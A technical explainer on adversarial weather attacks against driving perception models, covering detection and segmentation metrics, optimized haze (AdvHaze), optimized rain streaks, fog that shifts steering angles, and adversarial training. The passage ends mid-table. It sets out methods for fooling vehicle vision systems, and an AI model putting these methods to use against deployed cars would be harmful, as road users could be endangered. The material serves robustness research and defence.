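# Adversarial weather attacks on object detection and semantic segmentation for driving

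## Detectors, segmenters and weather chosen to make them fail

An adversarial weather attack makes a computer-vision model fail by adding synthetic fog, rain, snow or blur to an image and adjusting the settings until the model gets the image wrong. For driving, the models that matter most are object detectors, which find cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and semantic segmenters, which label every pixel of a street scene. Engineers have trained these models mostly on pictures taken in good weather, and ordinary bad weather can make them perform worse. An attack uses an optimizer, a program that searches for the weather in which a particular model performs worst.

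A photograph taken through a windscreen might show a car close by on the right and, far down the road, a pedestrian about 50 pixels tall waiting at the kerb. An image classifier gives one set of probabilities over class names for the whole picture, and the highest is probably "car". It has no good way to report the pedestrian as well.

A detector returns a list of any length, possibly empty. Each entry holds a rectangular box, a class name and a confidence between 0 and 1. A good output here would be a large box marked "car, 0.97" and a small one marked "pedestrian, 0.62". A segmenter gives every pixel one class from a fixed set. For example, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) uses 19 classes for evaluation, including road, sky, car and person. The near car becomes a big patch of "car" pixels and the pedestrian a few hundred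 "person" pixels. If two pedestrians stand shoulder to shoulder, their patches merge, because a segmenter doesn't return separate objects.

### Scoring boxes and pixels

Both tasks use intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 20 pixels wide and 50 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 5 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 15 × 50 = 750 pixels, the combined area is 1,000 + 1,000 − 750 = 1,250 pixels, and the IoU is 0.6. The same 5-pixel error on a car 200 pixels wide gives an IoU of about 0.95.

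A benchmark must then set how much overlap is enough. *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun), which introduced the KITTI driving benchmark, required more than 0.5 and counted a second box on the same object as an error. The benchmark's current rules, in cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012), require 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. They also set a minimum box height, which is 25 pixels at the "moderate" difficulty that decides the ranking, so pedestrians shorter than that don't count toward the score.

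Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a test set contains ten pedestrians and the detector reports eight boxes, six of them right, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.6. Lowering the confidence needed to report a box usually raises recall and lowers precision, so both values depend on the threshold the engineer chose.

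Average precision removes that dependence by averaging precision over levels of recall. Suppose there are three pedestrians, and the detector's four boxes, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right. When it finds the first, second and third pedestrian, precision is 1, 1 and 3/4, which averages to 0.92. (KITTI's version uses the same idea with 40 fixed levels of recall.) If fog hides the third pedestrian, the last term becomes zero and the average drops to 0.67. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these values over classes. If cars are the only other class and their average precision stays at 0.90, mAP drops from 0.91 to 0.78.

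Two mAP figures are comparable only if they use the same overlap rule. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports mAP at an IoU of 0.5. *Time to Shine* (Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll), a paper on training detectors with synthetic bad weather, averages mAP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which penalizes loosely fitting boxes much more.

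For segmenters the IoU formula runs over pixels instead of boxes:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the pixels of a class that the model labelled correctly, $FP$ the pixels it wrongly gave that label, and $FN$ the pixels of the class that it missed. If the true "person" area is 1,000 pixels and the model labels 600 of them correctly, misses 400 and labels 200 road pixels as "person", the IoU is 600/(600 + 200 + 400) = 0.5. Evaluators add up these counts over the whole test set, which, as Cordts and colleagues warn, favours objects that cover a large part of the image. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over classes, so IoUs of 0.95 for road, 0.85 for car and 0.5 for person give an mIoU of 0.77.

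### Choosing the weather

Write $x$ for the clear image, $y$ for its correct boxes or labels, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The loss $L$ is the number that training pushes down, and it grows as the output moves away from $y$. Let $g(x, w)$ be a program that renders weather with settings $w$ into the image, and $W$ the range of settings the attacker may use. The attack is then

$$\max_{w \in W} L(\theta, g(x, w), y).$$

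For uniform fog, $w$ can be a single number, the density in the standard fog equation. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (2020) tunes the intensity, direction and brightness of rain, under constraints that keep it looking like rain. If the renderer is differentiable, the search can use gradients. Each iteration renders the weather, runs the model and computes how the loss would change with each setting. It then moves the settings a little in the direction that raises the loss, and moves them back into $W$ if they have left it.

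If $W$ includes fog thick enough to hide the pedestrian, the optimizer will select it, and the model will fail where any camera or human would. An informative attack leaves the object visible. The boundary between visible and hidden is unclear even without added weather, since people failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes in KITTI's "hard" category, according to cvlibs.

Tests with unoptimized weather, whether real, rendered or randomly sampled, measure a model's average performance, while an optimized attack searches for the weather that harms it most. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian only in a narrow band of rain directions that covers 1 in 200 of the permitted settings. Ten random draws have about a 5% chance of landing in the band, and even a hit would hardly change the average score. An optimizer may find the band in a few steps if the loss rises smoothly toward it. Random disturbances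 are sometimes called attacks too. Chen and colleagues list Gaussian noise among theirs, though they note that it isn't optimized against the model.

The usual attack in this field has nothing to do with weather. It adds norm-bounded noise, a pixel perturbation that a mathematical norm keeps small. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the standard form, in which the altered image $\tilde{x}$ must satisfy

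$$\|\tilde{x} - x\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

Under the maximum norm, an $\epsilon$ of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 means the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8. The attacker can still change all of the roughly six million values in a two-megapixel colour image, each by too little for a person to notice.

A weather attack has only a few adjustable parameters, but it can change an image far more than norm-bounded noise can. Dense fog can visibly shift the colour of a distant building by a hundred steps, far outside the noise limit. Robustness to norm-bounded noise therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to fog, or vice versa. Attacks that set the fog density separately at every pixel fall between the two. They have most of the freedom of noise, and "weather" describes their results more loosely.

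### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attack uses the target model's gradients, so the attacker must have the model's parameters. A transfer attack needs no access to the target. The attacker optimizes the weather on another model and hopes that it also fools the target. Query-only access falls between these two, letting the attacker submit images to the target and see its outputs. Yan and Yin divide query-only attacks into score-based attacks, which use confidence values, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final output.

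Query-only access limits weather attacks less than noise attacks. If a weather effect has three settings with ten values each, a program can try all 1,000 combinations, but it can't try every combination of six million pixel values.

The attacker's aim also varies. *Poltergeist* (2021) uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabilization and so blur the picture. Its slides list three aims. Hiding turns an object "A" into nothing, creating turns nothing into "A", and altering turns "A" into "B". Hiding lowers recall and creating lowers precision. Altering lowers both, because the detector misses a pedestrian, for example, and also reports a traffic sign that isn't there.

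The categories of hiding, creating and altering fit detectors best. *Poltergeist* applies all three to object detection. *TPatch* (2024), which combines an adversarial patch with a similar acoustic technique, uses hiding and creating against detectors and altering against image classifiers. A segmenter that must label every pixel cannot leave a pedestrian unlabelled, so hiding the pedestrian always means changing the labels of those pixels to road, building or another class, which is a form of altering.

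### Two reasons to run such an attack

One reason to choose weather that makes a model fail is to simulate a malicious attacker. Such an attack has to be something a real person could do to a real vehicle, so assumptions about the attacker's access deserve suspicion. *TPatch* assumes that the attacker knows detection and classification algorithms similar to those in the victim's car, including their architecture and parameters, can buy the same model of camera, and can place ultrasonic transducers on the vehicle, on a following vehicle or at the roadside. These conditions are demanding but conceivable. An attacker cannot make it rain at a chosen junction, however, and rendered rain threatens a car only if someone can tamper with the images between the camera and the model or reproduce the effect physically.

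The other reason is to find dangerous natural conditions before vehicles encounter them on the road. *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* starts from the question of which kinds of rain make networks fail, and notes that answering it with natural rain takes a lot of labour and money. Yan and Yin likewise see synthetic weather disturbances as a tool for the "safety of the intended functionality", the part of automotive safety that covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation.

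In this second case, white-box access needs no justification because the developer owns the model, but the realism of the weather does. A search that returns physically impossible rain reveals something about the network but doesn't identify a road hazard. Finding the worst case also doesn't show how often it occurs. The worst fog in $W$ might occur on one morning in ten or one in ten thousand, and telling which requires weather records.

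### Training against the attack

The same formula gives a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

In words: find the parameters $\theta$ for which the loss is lowest on average over the training images, when an attacker has first picked the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ for each image. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Their set $S$ was a ball of norm-bounded noise and their models were image classifiers. For weather, the renderer takes the place of the added noise:

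$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{w \in W} L(\theta, g(x, w), y)\right].$$

In practice the two halves alternate. The program attacks the current model on a batch of images, updates the parameters on the attacked images, and then attacks the next batch afresh because the model has changed. In weather-adversarial training, the perturbation is weather or imitates its effect on the sensor. Ordinary training on bad weather, called augmentation, replaces the inner maximum with a random draw from $W$, which takes much less computation because it skips the search. Chen and colleagues list extra computation and possibly worse performance on clean images as drawbacks of adversarial training.

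Mądry and colleagues stress that if the loss is low for every permitted perturbation, no permitted attack succeeds. This guarantee covers only the set $S$ or $W$, and it holds only if the inner search found the worst case. Nobody can check that exhaustively for noise. With one or two weather settings, a fine grid comes close, which is an underrated advantage of having so few parameters.

To compare defences across papers with different models and scores, it helps to ask what share of the damage each one undoes. The recovery fraction is

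$$R = \frac{D_{\text{weather}} - S_{\text{weather}}}{S_{\text{clear}} - S_{\text{weather}}}$$

where $S$ is the score of the standard model and $D$ that of the defended one. Suppose, to invent a case, that a standard detector has an mAP of 80 in clear conditions and 50 in fog, and that a defended version reaches 65 in the same fog. The fog took away 30 points, the defence brought back 15, and $R$ is 0.5. A value of 1 means full recovery, and a negative value means the defence made things worse.

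$R$ is still 0.5 if the defended detector scores only 74 in clear conditions, so the clear-weather score has to be reported with it. When weather lowers the standard model's score by only a point or two, the denominator is so small that slight changes in the scores can change $R$ a lot. If the weather is optimized, the attacker should search again against the defended model, because reusing the images that fooled the standard model only tests a transfer attack, which is generally easier to withstand.

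### The driving datasets

Five datasets recur in this research. KITTI consists of real images that Geiger and colleagues recorded in and around a mid-size German city, all in clear weather. Its detection benchmark has 7,481 training and 7,518 test images. Cityscapes contains real street images from 50 cities, mostly in Germany, and 5,000 of them have fine pixel labels. Its makers deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) presents Foggy Cityscapes, which adds synthetic fog to the Cityscapes images at five densities, with visibility from about 600 metres down to 50. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) contains 100,000 videos from American drivers in real weather, with a weather tag on each, boxes for ten classes and pixel labels on 10,000 images. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains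 4,006 real images with pixel labels, split almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow.

These collections contain less real bad weather than their size suggests. Rothmeier and colleagues count KITTI and Cityscapes as 100% clear, and BDD100K as 82.8% clear with 0.2% fog. They also count a quarter of ACDC as clear, but those are its night images. The ACDC paper reports only 23 foggy images among BDD100K's pixel-labelled images and judges the labels on its bad-weather images unreliable. Any rain or fog in an experiment on KITTI is therefore synthetic, and KITTI has no real examples to check it against.

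Synthetic weather makes the effect of weather easier to measure. A foggy image in Foggy Cityscapes shows the same cars and pedestrians as its clear original and has the same labels, so any fall in the score comes from the fog. Scores from real clear days and real foggy days also differ because the streets and traffic differ. ACDC reduces these differences by pairing each bad-weather image with one taken from roughly the same spot in clear daylight. Its annotators, who spent 3.3 hours per image on average, used the clear image and the bad-weather video to label things they could not make out in the bad-weather image. A segmenter can therefore lose points on ACDC for missing a pedestrian that a person looking at the same image would also have missed.

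## Fog and haze on street scenes

Fog is the easiest bad weather to write as a formula, because its effect on a pixel depends mainly on how far away the object in that pixel is. Droplets scatter part of the object's light away from the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere towards it. The atmospheric scattering equation combines the two effects, pixel by pixel:

$$I = Jt + A(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

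$J$ is the colour the pixel would have in clear air, and $I$ is the colour the camera records. $A$ is the atmospheric light, the colour of fog too thick to see through. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It shrinks exponentially with the distance $d$, at a rate set by the scattering coefficient $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means denser fog. The fog in Foggy Cityscapes is generated with this equation, and *D-YOLO a robust framework for object detection in adverse weather conditions* (2024) uses it to add fog to ordinary photographs. Papers on "haze" use it too, and the word usually means the same thing as "fog".

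Converting $\beta$ to visibility makes it easier to interpret. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, assume that a person can see an object only if at least 5% of its contrast remains. The greatest visible distance is then $-\ln(0.05)/\beta$, or about $3/\beta$. A $\beta$ of 0.008 per metre gives 375 metres, which they call moderate fog, and 0.08 gives 37.5 metres, which they call dense.

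### A pedestrian at 15, 60 and 100 metres

In this example, $\beta$ is 0.02 per metre, which gives a visibility of about 150 metres. A pedestrian in a dark coat (brightness 50 on a scale of 0 to 255) stands just in front of a wall (brightness 130), and the fog has a brightness of 230. The camera has a focal length of 700 pixels, close to that of KITTI's cameras, and the pedestrian is 1.7 metres tall.

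| Distance | Transmission | Coat | Wall | Difference | Pedestrian's height in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.74 | 97 | 156 | 59 | 79 pixels |
| 60 m | 0.30 | 176 | 200 | 24 | 20 pixels |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 206 | 216 | 11 | 12 pixels |

In clear air the coat and the wall differ by 80 steps at any distance. In fog they differ by $80t$, because both pixels receive the same amount of atmospheric light, which cancels out when they are subtracted. The remaining contrast therefore depends on the fog's density and the distance, not on the fog's brightness.

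At 60 metres, fog reduces the contrast of a lorry and a pedestrian by the same proportion. But an object's height in the image shrinks as $1/d$ while its contrast shrinks as $e^{-\beta d}$, so a more distant object is both smaller and fainter. Moving a pedestrian from 15 to 60 metres leaves a sixteenth of the pixels at about 40% of the contrast. A lorry at 60 metres still covers enough pixels for a detector to find its faint outline, but a pedestrian or cyclist may not.

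KITTI's "moderate" difficulty excludes objects less than 25 pixels tall, which hides part of this effect. For this camera, that rules out every pedestrian beyond about 48 metres, where the transmission is still 0.39. A detector could miss all of them without any change in its moderate score.

### Unoptimized fog and rain on KITTI and Cityscapes

Halder and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose in rendered weather that was not chosen adversarially. They rendered 7,480 KITTI images for detection and 2,995 Cityscapes images for segmentation, each in seven levels of fog, with visibility from 750 metres down to 30, and seven levels of rain, from 1 to 200 millimetres an hour. They put moderate rain at roughly 10 millimetres an hour and heavy rain above 50. Outside the tropics, a rate of 200 usually lasts only a few minutes.

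Rendering fog requires a distance for every pixel. For KITTI, the distances came from combining the camera image with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. For Cityscapes, they were estimated from the camera image alone. The rendered rain has two parts. Drops too far away to fill a pixel blur together and dim the scene as thin fog would. Nearer drops become streaks, which a physical simulator places one by one to match the rainfall and the car's speed. Thirty-five people rated realism on a scale of 0 to 1, giving the rendered rain an average of 0.57 and photographs of real rain 0.78.

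The six detectors were DSOD, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN, SSD, MX-RCNN and YOLOv2, all pretrained to detect cars and pedestrians. In the heaviest rain, each lost at least 12% of its clear-weather mAP, and R-FCN, SSD and MX-RCNN lost 25–30%. Faster R-CNN and DSOD were the most robust in both rain and fog. The paper reports the fog results only as curves, which show performance falling roughly linearly as the fog thickens. Halder and colleagues call rain's effect "chaotic" because a streak may or may not cross a particular object. Large objects facing the camera were mostly still detected even in heavy rain. The journal version, *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), adds that distant objects, which are generally small, were more likely to be hidden by the fog-like part of the rain.

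The segmenters did much worse. Each of the six lost at least 30% of its score in heavy fog and nearly 60% or more in the strongest rain. ESPNet, one of the best three in clear weather, lost 85% in rain of 200 millimetres an hour and came last.

Rain hurts segmentation more than fog does, which is a little surprising because the rain in this experiment dims the scene much less. The fog-like part of the rain has the transmission $e^{-0.312 R^{0.67} d}$, where $R$ is the rainfall in millimetres an hour and $d$ is the distance in kilometres. At 200 millimetres an hour, $\beta$ is about 0.011 per metre, which gives a visibility of 275 metres. An object 60 metres away then keeps 52% of its contrast, compared with about 0.25% in the thickest fog, where visibility is 30 metres.

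Most of the damage must therefore come from the streaks, and Halder and colleagues suggest the same cause. This is plausibly because fog barely obscures the road and nearby cars, which fill much of a street image, whereas streaks run across the whole image. A segmenter has to label each pixel under the streaks, while a detector can find a car from the parts between them.

The comparison of rain with fog is fairly solid because both tests used the same segmenters, images and scoring, though no common scale matches rainfall to visibility. The comparison of segmenters with detectors is weaker because the two groups worked on different images, with different metrics and with depth maps of different quality. A 60% loss for segmenters and a 15% loss for detectors therefore don't show that segmentation is four times as fragile. The models are also old.

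In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five newer detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, which includes real fog. In fog, the average precision for people fell by 9–13%, depending on the detector. For cars, it fell by less than 1% with four detectors and by 11% with DETR, which uses a transformer. Fog seems to have hidden people more than it created false detections of them. Faster R-CNN's recall for people fell from 0.59 to 0.53, while its precision fell only from 0.35 to 0.33.

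The overall score did not show any of this. YOLO11m's mAP rose from 0.682 in clear weather to 0.688 in fog because its scores for buses and trucks went up. Each class has equal weight in the mean, even though the foggy test images contain only 23 buses, compared with 2,134 cars and 238 people. The clear images come from American roads and the foggy ones from Europe, so fog alone does not account for the drop for people or the rise for buses. Still, scores fell more for people than for cars with all five detectors, as the equation predicts, though only barely for DETR.

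### AdvHaze

None of this fog was optimized. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *AdvHaze*, turned the scattering equation into a white-box attack by treating the atmospheric light $A$ and the coefficient $\beta$ as the settings to optimize. A network called MiDaS first estimates the scene's depth from the photograph, and the attack leaves that depth map alone. It starts from $A$ = 0.9, on a scale where 1 is white, and $\beta$ = 0.1, and takes ten gradient steps of 0.01 in each setting. Fixed limits keep both settings near their starting values. With so few steps, $\beta$ can't leave the range from 0 to 0.2 in any case, nor $A$ the range from 0.8 to 1. (MiDaS estimates relative depth, so these values of $\beta$ don't translate into metres of visibility.)

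Gao and colleagues built two versions. The first uses the same $A$ and $\beta$ across the whole image, so the attacker controls two numbers. The second gives each pixel its own $A$ and $\beta$, then blurs both maps with a Gaussian filter so they don't look like noise. It also keeps the three colour channels of $A$ equal to prevent coloured haze. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, a usual size for classifiers, the attacker controls about 100,000 numbers in the second version before the blurring.

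They tested both versions on four image classifiers, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs of everyday things in 1,000 categories. The success rate is the share of images the classifier got wrong.

| Classifier | Uniform haze | Haze that varies across the image |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 2.9% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.4% | 99.5% |
| Inception-V3 | 8.2% | 96.4% |
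| MobileNet-V2 | 9.1% | 99.95% |

The gap between the columns is the most useful result in the paper. Uniform haze that follows the depth map hardly ever fooled a classifier, even with white-box access. The narrow range of $\beta$ may be part of the reason, since a wide enough range would include haze that hides everything. But the varying haze, with the same starting point and step size, succeeded almost every time, so the freedom to vary the haze explains the difference.

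That freedom means transmission no longer depends on distance alone. In uniform fog, two pedestrians at the same distance are equally faint, and a farther one is always fainter. Suppose the haze starts with a transmission of 0.37 for both pedestrians. If the attack lowers $\beta$ to 0 around one and raises it to 0.2 around the other, their transmissions become 1 (perfectly clear) and 0.14. The haze can also leave a distant building sharper than a nearby car. Blurring the maps makes such haze look smooth in the picture, but it may still be impossible in a real street.

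The difference also held in transfer attacks, where haze optimized on one classifier fooled another in 20–46% of the ImageNet cases when it varied across the image and in 2–7% when it was uniform. But Gao and colleagues didn't test random haze that varies just as smoothly as a control, so one can't tell how much of the effect came from the optimization and how much from patchiness absent from the classifiers' training data.

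*AdvHaze* tests only classifiers, where a mild error can count as a successful attack. In one example, the haze changes the predicted label from "lakeside" to "alp", which a person might also use for a misty lake below a mountain. The paper has no evidence on whether the same method would make a detector miss a pedestrian.

Later work on optimized fog relies even less on scene depth. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) attacks classifiers of satellite and aerial photographs. The attack generates a cloud-like pattern from Perlin noise, a standard graphics technique for natural-looking textures, adjusts it using the model's gradients, and blends it into the photograph at one fixed strength everywhere. In the scattering equation, this would mean a single transmission for the whole image and an atmospheric light that varies from place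 to place. The attack made the classifier predict the attacker's chosen class in 97.7% of cases on one dataset and 99.9% on another. Leaving out depth is reasonable for a camera looking straight down, since everything on the ground is about equally far away, but on a street it would put as much fog on the car in front as on the buildings at the end of the road.

### Fog that changes the steering angle

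In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) attacked steering models rather than object detection or segmentation models. A steering model takes in a road image and returns one number, the angle of the steering wheel.

Their fog doesn't come from the scattering equation either. They used CycleGAN, a method that trains a neural network to turn images of one sort into images of another without needing matched pairs. About 3,700 frames from a public set of clear driving footage served as the one sort, and about 3,700 photographs of real fog in and around Zurich as the other. To the usual training loss they added a term that rewards the generator for moving the steering angle:

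$$L_{\text{total}} = 0.8\,L_{\text{CycleGAN}} + 0.2\,\bigl(m - |N(\phi(x)) - N(x)|\bigr).$$

$N(x)$ is the steering angle for the clear image, $N(\phi(x))$ is the angle for the fogged one, and $m$ is the minimum change sought, 0.5 radians or about 30 degrees. As written, $m$ is a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradients. Yet the paper reports worse images with $m$ at 0 than at 0.5, a difference that the formula alone doesn't account for. The optimization happens once, during training, and the trained generator then fogs any new image in a single pass.

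The fog changed the steering angles predicted by two models trained on clear images, AutoPilot and one from Comma AI, by an average of 1.81 and 1.88 radians respectively. Each change is equivalent to turning the steering wheel more than 100 degrees, in scenes where a person would steer the same way as without the fog.

To find out what the added term contributed, Machiraju and Balasubramanian compared this fog with fog from an ordinary CycleGAN. For the same scene, the two kinds of fog led to steering angles that differed by 1.09 radians with AutoPilot and 0.76 with the Comma AI model. Both changed the pixels by about the same amount, so the optimized fog wasn't heavier overall. This is a better control than *AdvHaze* has. But the paper doesn't report how far the ordinary fog moved the steering angle from its value on the clear image, so the comparison shows only that the two fogs had different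 effects, not how much worse the optimized fog was.

The fog's realism is also uncertain. Ten people compared the optimized fog with photographs of actual fog, and on average about 48% found it realistic enough. The images were only 128 × 128 pixels, and the generator could alter anything in them, including the lane markings and the edge of the road. Raising the weight of the added term from 0.2 to 0.5 severely degraded the image quality.

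Retraining both steering models on fogged images cut the average deviation by around 90%, to 0.17 radians for AutoPilot and 0.20 for Comma AI. The paper doesn't mention training a new generator against the retrained models, so the test may only show how well fog made to attack the original models transfers to the retrained ones.

### What a fair test on detectors would need

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that optimizes haze directly against a detector or segmenter for street scenes. Zhuang and colleagues do describe an earlier attack that used simulated fog, snow and sun flares against detectors for aerial images. The attack in *Fooling the Image Dehazing Models by First Order Gradient* (2023) worsened the segmentation of foggy street scenes by targeting the network that removes haze before segmentation.

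The closest work on driving detectors is a search over one setting, fog strength. In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) thickened the fog on each of 100 images, 60 of them from dashboard cameras, in steps of 2.5% until the detector gave a different class or moved its box too far. On average, Detectron2 failed at 54% of full strength, YOLOv5s at 59%, YOLOv11s at 61% and Faster R-CNN at 70%.

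This method finds the thinnest fog that breaks a particular model on a particular image, which is useful for ranking detectors. It is less informative about real roads, because its fog percentages come from a graphics library's scale and don't correspond to any visibility in metres. It also tracks only the best-recognized object in each image, which is unlikely to be a distant pedestrian. Pettersen and Zhu treat Faster R-CNN's 70% as the point above which to expect failure, but that figure is a mean with a standard deviation of 18 points, so many images must have failed in much thinner fog.

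Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, have most of the parts for a fair test. They add fog to all 7,481 labelled KITTI images with a transmission of $e^{-0.06sd}$, where the strength $s$ runs from 0 to 1 in nine levels. The thickest setting corresponds to a visibility of 50 metres. Low light, rain, snowfall and snow on the ground have nine levels each too. The program then looks for the combinations in which a detector no longer reaches an F1 score of 0.65. (F1 is a single number that combines precision and recall.)

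Li and colleagues' results suggest that weather failures are quite specific to the model. YOLO11s had the best F1 of three detectors in clear conditions, at 0.782. With half-strength fog and the lowest light, it scored 0.643 and was the only one to fall below the performance requirement, while Faster R-CNN scored 0.663 and RT-DETR-L 0.667. When the researchers predicted one detector's failures from another's, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with about 1% when they used the detector's own measurements. This suggests that attacks using uniform fog may transfer poorly between detectors. Combined effects also did more harm than single ones. Detectors stayed above the requirement at every strength tested in 10 of 15 cases with a single effect, but in only 2 of 21 with three effects together.

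However, the study covers only vehicles, and it maps the boundary of acceptable performance without searching for the worst point inside it. Adapting it to attack pedestrian detection would require different labels and a different search target. Ensuring that the result is meaningful would be harder, and would depend on the depth map, the density and the control.

Synthetic fog needs accurate depth. If a depth map puts a pedestrian at 90 metres who is actually at 60, then at $\beta$ = 0.02 the transmission drops from 0.30 to 0.17, and the effect of the depth error is wrongly attributed to the attack. Errors at outlines are worse, because a map that is misaligned by a few pixels draws a halo around each person, which an optimizer could exploit. Halder and colleagues realigned their depth maps with the images to avoid such artefacts. Lidar doesn't reach the sky or the far distance, so *A Data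 Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) fills in estimated depth there. Simulators avoid these depth errors, but their streets are synthetic too. *FogDrive* (2026) provides identical simulated scenes in clear air and at three fog densities. Without depth data, the fog is a pattern laid over the image. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of drone detection, this pattern is always thickest at the centre of the image and is described as a heuristic.

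Each scene should also have one density. This restriction separates the two columns of the *AdvHaze* results. It is a little too strict, since real fog is often uneven. For that reason, Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025) treat fog as only locally uniform in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*. A later experiment could let the density vary slowly along the street, with distance measured in metres of air rather than image pixels.

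With one density per scene, the search is almost trivial because denser fog nearly always does more harm, so the optimizer will tend to return the densest fog allowed. Compared with random fog from the whole permitted range, the attack would look powerful simply because its fog was thicker. The control must therefore be random fog of the same density on the same images, and only the drop in performance beyond that control can be attributed to the optimizer.

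At a fixed density, only the atmospheric light $A$ is left to optimize. Under the scattering equation, changing $A$ makes the whole foggy image brighter or darker but leaves the difference between a pedestrian and the wall behind at $80t$. The score of a detector that depended only on contrast should therefore barely change. A sharp drop would reveal a sensitivity to overall brightness, which a developer could probably train away.

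If fog density can vary within a scene, random fog with the same average density isn't a sufficient control. An optimizer could keep the average $\beta$ at 0.02 but raise the local value to 0.06 between the camera and a pedestrian 60 metres away, which cuts that person's transmission from 0.30 to 0.03. That is below the 5% threshold, so a human driver couldn't see the pedestrian either. The random fog would have to match the attack's transmission at each labelled person and vehicle. Scores would also have to be broken down by class and distance, because the average in Mahin and colleagues' test hid the losses on people.

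A worst case found this way would still need checking against real fog, and there are few real images to use. Mahin and colleagues had 490 foggy images from ACDC, and *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 101 in Foggy Driving, another real collection. These are enough to confirm a large average effect on people or cars, but probably too few to include the particular fog an optimizer selects.

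## Optimized rain against a detector on KITTI

Researchers have optimized rain, unlike haze, directly against a detector of road users. In *It's Raining Cats or Dogs?* (later retitled *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception*), Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) attacked Faster R-CNN on KITTI's street images and cut its mAP from 74.6 to 5.6. A drop that large could mean that some kinds of rain are very dangerous for detectors, or that an optimizer can give ordinary adversarial noise the shape of rain. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how the attack generates its rain and how the same detector performs on similar rain that was not optimized.

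### From bright dots to streaks

A raindrop moves while the camera's shutter is open, so it appears in the photograph as a streak. To imitate this, the program starts with a black image the size of the photograph and picks 0.5% of its pixels at random. It gives each one a random brightness between 0.7 and 1, where 1 is white, and each of these dots will become a drop. The program then shifts the dots in small, equal steps along a direction that they all share. It keeps a copy after each step, multiplies each copy by a weight, and adds the copies to the photograph, where they join up into streaks:

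$$R_p = \sum_{i=0}^{n} k_{p,i}\,T_i(N_p), \qquad X' = X + \sum_p R_p.$$

$N_p$ is the dot for drop $p$, and $T_i$ moves it by $i$ of the $n$ steps. The weight $k_{p,i}$ sets how bright the streak is at that point, and the list of weights for one drop is its kernel. $X$ is the clear photograph and $X'$ is the rainy one. If a drop has a brightness of 0.9 and all its weights are 0.2, it brightens every pixel on its path by 0.18, or about 46 on a scale of 0 to 255. Across a dark coat with a brightness of 50, it draws a line with a brightness of 96.

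Against a classifier, the attack is an ordinary white-box gradient search that adjusts the direction and every weight over 20 iterations. No weight may exceed 0.3, and the length of the shift has a similar limit. Zhai and colleagues chose these limits because looser ones made the attack stronger but made the rain look worse.

The paper describes the attack as tuning the intensity, direction and brightness of rain. Its formula includes the dots among the variables to optimize, which would cover intensity, but the published algorithm updates only the direction and the weights. The dots therefore seem to stay in their random initial positions, though the optimizer can still remove individual drops by lowering their weights to zero.

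### Weather or structured noise?

The search involves far more than three settings. Direction is a single setting, but brightness varies by drop because each drop has its own kernel. A KITTI image of 1,242 × 375 pixels has 465,750 pixels, so a density of 0.005 gives about 2,300 adjustable drops. With ten steps, for example, each drop would have eleven weights, and the optimizer would control about 25,600 numbers. The kernel's dimensions also allow separate weights for the three colour channels, which would triple that total.

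Like real rain, the streaks are sparse and parallel, and in the ten-step example they would cover at most 5.5% of the image. But in real rain, a streak's brightness depends on the drop's size, its distance and the light around it, so the brightness of neighbouring streaks is related. The attack doesn't link the brightness of neighbouring streaks, or even of the two ends of one streak. Its rain also has no depth and lacks the fog-like veil of distant drops that Halder and colleagues included in theirs.

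Some tests on the image classifier Inception v3 suggest that the attack works much as noise does. Zhai and colleagues tightened one limit at a time and left the others at their usual values:

| Limit | Usual value | Success | Tightened value | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
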